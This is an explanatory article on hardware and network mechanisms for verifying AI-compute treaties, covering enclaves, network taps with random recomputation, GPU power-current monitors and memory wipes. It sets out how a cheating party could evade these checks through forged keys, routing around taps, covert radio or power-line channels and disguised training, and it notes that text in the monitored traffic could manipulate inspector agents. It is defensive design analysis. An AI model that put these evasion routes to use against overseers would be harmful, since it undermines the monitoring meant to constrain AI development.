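Ansari also sees a deadline for adding new security features to chips. Governments can demand these features because so few companies make advanced chips, chiefly TSMC, Samsung and Intel. In Ansari's pessimistic scenario, this leverage fades by about 2032 as China builds its own chip industry and developers learn to train models across scattered sites. In the optimistic scenario, it lasts until about 2036. If a manufacturer began designing a module in January 2027 and needed 5.5 to 8 years to bring it into widespread use, the module would arrive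 between mid-2032 and early 2035, which is too late in the pessimistic scenario.

Ansari's security standard would save some time. It requires hardware to make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and criminals, but for states the hardware only has to leave evidence of tampering, so a tamper-evident enclosure would be enough. Petrie and Aarne think such an enclosure could be ready for deployment within one to three years, after 2 to 10 person-years of work to adapt existing seals, locks and cameras. They would leave more ambitious enclosures to a separate project, perhaps run by governments with access to classified research.

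### Starting early with weaker hardware

Computing power is doubling every 10 months, so each year without modules multiplies the amount of unprotected hardware by 2.3, and a four-year design phase would multiply it by 28. A mediocre module that arrives early could therefore leave a state with less hidden capacity than an excellent one that arrives late.

Early systems can also make later agreements possible. Harack and colleagues note that new ways of verifying missiles gave negotiators more options towards the end of the Cold War, and eventually led to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. Ansari would start now with chip registers, identity checks on cloud customers and common security specifications, and build the harder mechanisms in parallel. Petrie and Aarne also expect that software developed to check workloads in commercial enclaves could later run on dedicated hardware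 that receives the same information.

The case for waiting is that an early system might fail publicly. Suppose that in early 2025 two rivals had signed a treaty that relied entirely on Intel's attestation. When researchers disclosed TEE.fail that autumn, every report from an affected server would have become doubtful, and no update could have fixed the processors. Either government could have left the treaty and blamed the hardware, even if nobody had cheated. Voters and legislators might then have distrusted a better system later.

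Ansari wants research to start soon but shares this concern. A weak mechanism could create a false sense of security and delay a stronger one, and a law that requires technology nobody has built cannot be enforced. Ansari therefore advises governments to fund the research before they require the technology.

The damage from a broken system depends on how much the treaty relies on it. If enclave reports are one source of evidence among several, the parties can stop accepting them and send more inspectors. They could agree on this response in advance, and give each hardware standard an expiry date so that a temporary measure does not become permanent. These steps would not recover a stolen model, so it makes sense to use the weaker hardware only for locating chips and checking less sensitive work.

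The table compares the hardware routes with a treaty that relies on inspectors alone.

| Route | Delay | Cost | Coverage | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and interviews, no new hardware | Shortest | Idle data centers if inspectors cannot check their work | Declared sites | Hidden sites and loyal accomplices |
| Commercial enclaves | Short on supported chips; 1–4 years for stronger versions | 1.0–7.5% lower speed in Nvidia's tests | Recent chips with the feature | Cheap physical attacks and keys under the vendor's control |
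| Retrofitted network device and tamper-evident enclosure | About 2–5 years | Unknown unit price; slower repairs | Old and new chips, if operators cooperate | An owner who deceives the device or separates it from the chip |
| Module built into new chips | 3.7 to more than 8 years | Unknown unit price; a new chip design | About 81% of computing power two years after launch at the measured growth rate | Old chips and hidden changes at the factory |

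## Designs that need no mutually trusted chip

In each of the hardware routes, the verifier ultimately has to trust a report from a chip in the prover's building. Cankaya thinks states can avoid this. Each side would rely only on security chips it made itself and compare its results with the other side's. The few parts that both sides had to trust would contain no chips.

In this design, devices on the data center's cables hash all the traffic that passes through them. The verifier later picks some of the hashes at random and checks them by having the work that produced the traffic redone.

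### From the cable to a verdict

Suppose a customer's question to a chatbot enters a pod, a group of perhaps a few hundred AI chips that can communicate with the outside only through monitored cables. The answer comes back the same way. A network tap on each cable copies the traffic, groups the data packets and hashes each group. The tap does not distinguish a chatbot's answer from a file download, and ideally it runs no software that an attacker could change.

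The tap sends the hashes out through an optical fiber. A splitter gives both sides the same signal, and both store the hashes. The prover also keeps the traffic, or enough information to recreate it, and repeats the hashing to confirm that the tap has sent only the hashes. Each side records when the hashes arrive. The tap doesn't add timestamps, because someone could rig it to hide stolen data in their last digits.

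When the verifier challenges a hash, the check happens in an isolated room inside the prover's data center, so the secret data never leave the site. The room holds at least three small clusters of computers. The prover, the verifier and a third party each trust one of the clusters, and every cluster receives the same input.

1. The prover supplies the traffic behind the challenged hashes and a description of the work.
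2. Each cluster hashes the traffic again and reassembles it into prompts, answers and files.
3. Each cluster runs the declared model on the declared input and compares the output with the recorded traffic.
4. Each cluster checks the work against the treaty's rules, for example by looking up the model on an approved list.
5. The clusters compare verdicts and release one only if they agree.

If everything is in order, the released verdict can contain only the challenged hashes. If the prover cannot produce data that match a hash, it fails the challenge. A recomputed output that differs from the recorded one is more ambiguous, because the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault. If the clusters disagree, no verdict is released and the parties investigate.

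Rerunning a large model takes powerful AI chips, and neither side can be sure what is inside them. Cankaya proposes that a small processor that one side trusts control a GPU that it does not trust. The processor gives the GPU the input but withholds the prover's declared output, so a sabotaged GPU cannot simply copy it. The processor then compares the GPU's output with the declared one itself. This protection is probably incomplete, because the prover chooses much of the input and could hide a signal in it that makes the GPU return a prearranged false result. Using GPUs from different manufacturers would make this attack harder.

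### Glass instead of silicon

Both sides would still have to inspect the parts that control where data can go. The simplest fiber splitter consists of glass fibers fused together so that light entering one leaves through two. A one-way link has a laser at one end, a light detector at the other and a component between them that blocks returning light. Enclosures stop anyone from running a cable around a tap.

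Inspectors can examine such a splitter under a microscope. They only have to confirm that it is passive optics, whereas a chip inspector has to rule out a malicious change among a very large number of transistors. If a thorough test would destroy the splitter, either side could remove one without warning, replace it with a spare and send it to a laboratory.

The prover may still worry that the verifier's tap hides data in the brightness or timing of its light. To prevent this, the prover can pass the tap's signal through its own gateway, which converts the light to electricity and back and sends the hashes on in batches. The verifier may then worry that the gateway has altered the hashes, so another splitter sends a copy of the gateway's output back to the tap for comparison. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues designed a gateway that applies this kind of cross-checking to all traffic in and out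 of a cluster.

The verifier's cluster could still leak a little secret information by disagreeing with the others on purpose, since each false disagreement could convey one bit. The parties would have to agree in advance on how many faults to tolerate.

### How many checks the verifier needs

The number of checks depends on how rare a violation the verifier wants to detect, and hardly at all on how much work the data center does. If n random checks find nothing wrong, the verifier can be 95% confident that

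share of work in violation < about 3 ÷ n.

Cankaya imagines 200,000 GPUs that answer 17 billion requests a day. After a day of about 10,800 clean checks, the verifier could rule out violations in more than 0.028% of requests. Ten such days would lower the limit to 0.0028%. If every request took the same amount of computing, undetected violations could then use the capacity of at most about six GPUs (0.0028% of 200,000).

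Random checks also make zero-knowledge proofs more practical, because the prover would need them only for the sampled answers. Proving every answer would be far too slow. A system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. At that speed, 100 GPUs, or 0.05% of the imaginary fleet, could produce the 10,800 proofs in about a day. For a model 100 times larger, Cankaya expects each proof to take about ten times as long.

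If the technique matures, Cankaya would use it in place of the isolated room, and none of the verifier's machines would handle the prover's data. But most current systems reveal the model's architecture. They also calculate with whole numbers, so their results don't exactly match those of AI chips, which round fractions.

### Repeating a computation exactly

Rounding is a problem for ordinary recomputation too. A computer rounds after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the type of chip, the software, how the operator divided the model among chips and how many requests the chips processed together. Cankaya argues that if the prover records these details and the exact model, another kind of processor can imitate the original rounding. Of the recorded details, only the number of requests processed together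 changes during normal service. Cankaya has demonstrated the method on Qwen3 4B, a small open model, with a program not yet optimized for speed.

Training is harder to repeat. Each step starts from the result of the one before, so a verifier checking step 50,000 needs the model's full state at step 49,999. Critics of Cankaya's draft add that one unpredictable component or software update can prevent an exact match, and that companies might have to re-engineer much of their training software. A treaty could begin by verifying inference and test new models only after training, but the verifier would then learn little about how the prover had trained them.

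Training also moves far more data between chips than a chatbot sends to its users. The verifier could treat the whole training cluster as one pod and tap only its outer cables, or tap randomly chosen cables inside it. But each tap uses a splitter that diverts some of the light, and engineers still don't know whether the fastest links, which carry 53 to 112 billion signals a second, would work reliably with the light that remains.

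Even the outer cables carry much traffic unrelated to customers' questions, such as maintenance sessions and file transfers. Cankaya's cost estimate assumes that this other traffic is at most about 100 times the traffic from customers. Nobody has published measurements that settle whether this is true, and Cankaya lists as an open question whether operators could make nearly all outgoing traffic reproducible.

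### What could get past the taps

Taps deal with hidden work better than attestation reports do. The prover could still start a secret job, but the results would have to leave the pod. If random checks can account for the traffic on every cable, the prover would need another way to send them out, such as radio waves or signals on the power lines.

Cankaya proposes suppressing these signals with jammers, power-line filters and enclosures, and considers it much more achievable to push their data rate below kilobits a second than to eliminate them. At one kilobit a second, sending out a model with a trillion 8-bit parameters would take about 250 years, but the same channel could carry about 20 words of text a second. The defenses would therefore do much more to stop the prover from using a secretly trained model than to stop an approved model from sending out short answers for a forbidden purpose.

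The clusters would run "inspector agents", which are language models that read the recorded traffic and report whether it served a forbidden purpose. These agents can make mistakes, and text in the traffic might manipulate them. If the agents regularly raise false alarms, a cheater can claim that a correct alarm is another mistake.

Leaks in the other direction need stricter limits. In the isolated room, the verifier's own machines work on the prover's models and customer data, and Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits could matter. The room might need only three racks of equipment, so it would be easier to guard than the rest of the site. But a treaty covering many data centers would need many such rooms, or a secure way to bring data to a shared one.

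The verifier would also have to monitor the rest of the site constantly, including who entered, which devices they touched, the taps' cabling and the outer perimeter. This is at least as intrusive as the monitoring that commercial enclaves would require under a treaty. One advantage of the taps is that inspectors can find an unauthorized cable as long as it is in place, whereas a stolen attestation key may leave no evidence.

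### Measuring a GPU's current

Some evidence does not require access to the data. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of the current a GPU drew while idle, training models or running them. The sensor was a coil fitted around the power cable, so the measurement did not depend on anything the chip reported.

Kimpson fitted a statistical model only to permitted work (here, idling and inference) and treated anything unlike it as suspicious, so the verifier did not need examples of forbidden work. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised with five evasion strategies. When training alternated with declared inference, the monitor detected all 188 episodes, with a median delay of 3 seconds.

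This is a large advance since 2025, when Harack and colleagues judged that detailed measurements could not yet reliably identify work that nobody had tried to disguise. The monitor also raised only one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But if every GPU at a 10,000-GPU site had such a monitor with the same alarm rate, inspectors would receive about 27,000 false alarms a day. One event is too few for a precise rate, but a verifier would still need an automatic second check, such as recomputation, before sending inspectors.

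The method also depends on an honest recording of permitted work. When Kimpson left idling out of the recording, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the declared idle time, so the mistake was obvious. An operator who secretly trains a model during the recording poses a greater danger, because the monitor can then miss hidden training later and raise no alarms during declared work. Inspectors would need another way to confirm what the GPU was running during the recording, so a current sensor can extend an earlier check but cannot replace it.

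*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) uses a similar coil on an Nvidia H200 hosted by Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm. The recordings cover 17 AI models and three methods of training, with ten runs of each combination, as well as 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Another 680 recordings test four evasion strategies. This is a good range of software but only one GPU, and a data center has many GPUs and several types of server. An operator who knew how the monitor worked could also keep adjusting a forbidden job until its current looked ordinary.

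### Plan A and its critics

The best-known proposal of this kind is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026. It describes a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast. The aim is to slow development enough for the world to prepare, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

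Plan A's scheme for monitoring computing does not rely on enclaves or sealed modules. Operators would remove the fast network that connects racks of AI chips for training, limit the speed of the remaining network and regularly wipe the chips' memory. Taps and recomputation would check what the racks send out.

Critics have asked whether the speed limit would slow training enough. Suppose each rack could send 10 megabytes a second, which is probably enough for a chatbot. An update to a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, would take

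10^12 ÷ 10^7 = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

But developers have learned to send less. The team that trained the Covenant-72B model shrank its updates to 1/146 of their usual size, at four bytes per parameter, and sent them only once every 30 steps. For the trillion-parameter model, such an update would take

4 × 10^12 ÷ 146 ÷ 10^7 ≈ 2,740 seconds, or about 46 minutes.

If each step takes 10 seconds, the rack computes for 5 minutes and then spends 46 minutes sending, so training is roughly ten times slower. Even at that speed, a large data center could still do a great deal of training. But Covenant-72B used only 20 copies of the model, and nobody has shown that the method works with thousands.

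Memory wipes would make this harder by deleting whatever a rack had stored since the last wipe. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes how a verifier could confirm a wipe without trusting the machine. The machine fills its memory with numbers calculated from a starting value that the verifier supplies. The verifier then requests the numbers at random locations and allows too little time to recalculate them, so the machine can return them in time only if it has stored them.

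Amodo first tried this on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, and wiped more than 1,900 megabytes of its 2 gigabytes of working memory. Based on later tests on server hardware, the firm estimates that wiping a tray of Nvidia GB200 chips would take about 43 minutes, or more than 24 hours with the disks included. That is too long for a daily wipe, so Amodo is looking at data-center designs that keep the disks apart from the chips.

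Another criticism is that recomputation confirms only that a certain program produced a certain output, a test that a training program can pass as well as a chatbot can. Plan A would therefore allow only programs and models from an approved list. The verifier's recomputing machines could also leak users' conversations and research methods, which are small enough to send through a very slow channel. Such leaks would matter less under Plan A, which would make much AI research public, than under a treaty between states that want to keep their methods secret.

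### Prototypes in 2026

Engineers have begun to build parts of these systems. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the firm's pilot, which combines taps and recomputation on a rack of H200s. The pilot uses DiFR, a method that accepts small rounding differences instead of requiring exact repetition. Amodo has separate projects on network packet hashing, power analysis and tap design.

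Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a testbed of H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods. The team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. This is a harder test than the enclave pilots with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, in which nobody had a reason to cheat. Neither the testbed nor the pilots have shown that a verification system of this kind works across a whole data center.

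### Two systems side by side

States could use both taps and enclaves. Harack and colleagues propose one scheme based on commercial chips and another based on network devices and enclosures. If states ran both, the verifier could compare two independent records of the same work.

For example, the prover might use a stolen key to forge a report that a server was running an approved model. The forgery would not change the hashes of the traffic the server had sent, so if the verifier challenged those hashes, the approved model would probably fail to reproduce the traffic. If the prover instead routed some requests around a tap, an honest enclave's log would list requests that the tap had never recorded.

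The two records would not be fully independent, because both approaches rely on physical monitoring of the same building and on the same neutral data center. A corrupt inspection team could therefore undermine both. Each added device that handles unencrypted data is also another place where secrets could leak. Still, combining the two approaches would let a treaty start with the enclaves that data centers already have and add taps as they became available.

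### Whether the taps are purpose-built hardware

Cankaya writes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that engineers could in principle build the whole system from off-the-shelf components. Network taps are common. Deutsche Börse, for instance, uses 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy and timestamp the traffic on its stock exchange. Cankaya adds that operators can retrofit taps to any AI data center, which they cannot do with mechanisms inside the chips.

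But a treaty would need more than an ordinary tap. Cankaya knows of no commercial product that hashes traffic at full speed with the minimal circuitry the design calls for. Researchers at Rice University have built a device that removes hidden signals from network traffic, but they used a programmable switch, and nobody has built the fixed-circuit version Cankaya wants. The small processors that supervise the GPUs may also need custom FPGAs.

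Each side also needs chips that it trusts, even if the other side does not. Every tap contains a signal processor that turns light into bits, and Cankaya acknowledges that securing the supply of such processors for even one country's security agencies takes years and expensive infrastructure. That is hard to reconcile with Cankaya's aim of deploying the system in weeks or months.

The taps and gateways are therefore purpose-built hardware too, though simpler than the flexHEG module. The important difference is that both states have to trust the same guarantee processor, while only one state has to trust each security chip in Cankaya's design. Such a chip can be small. Cankaya cites TrustGuard, a research prototype that checks another processor's results before releasing them, whose circuit takes only 3,543 lines of code to describe.

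In exchange, the states have more to do outside the chip, including posting guards, installing shielding, inspecting cables and agreeing on a procedure for every mismatch. Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For a site with $5 billion of hardware, those limits would be $500 million and $50 million. These are targets, not estimates, and the states would have to pay the guards for as long as the treaty lasted.
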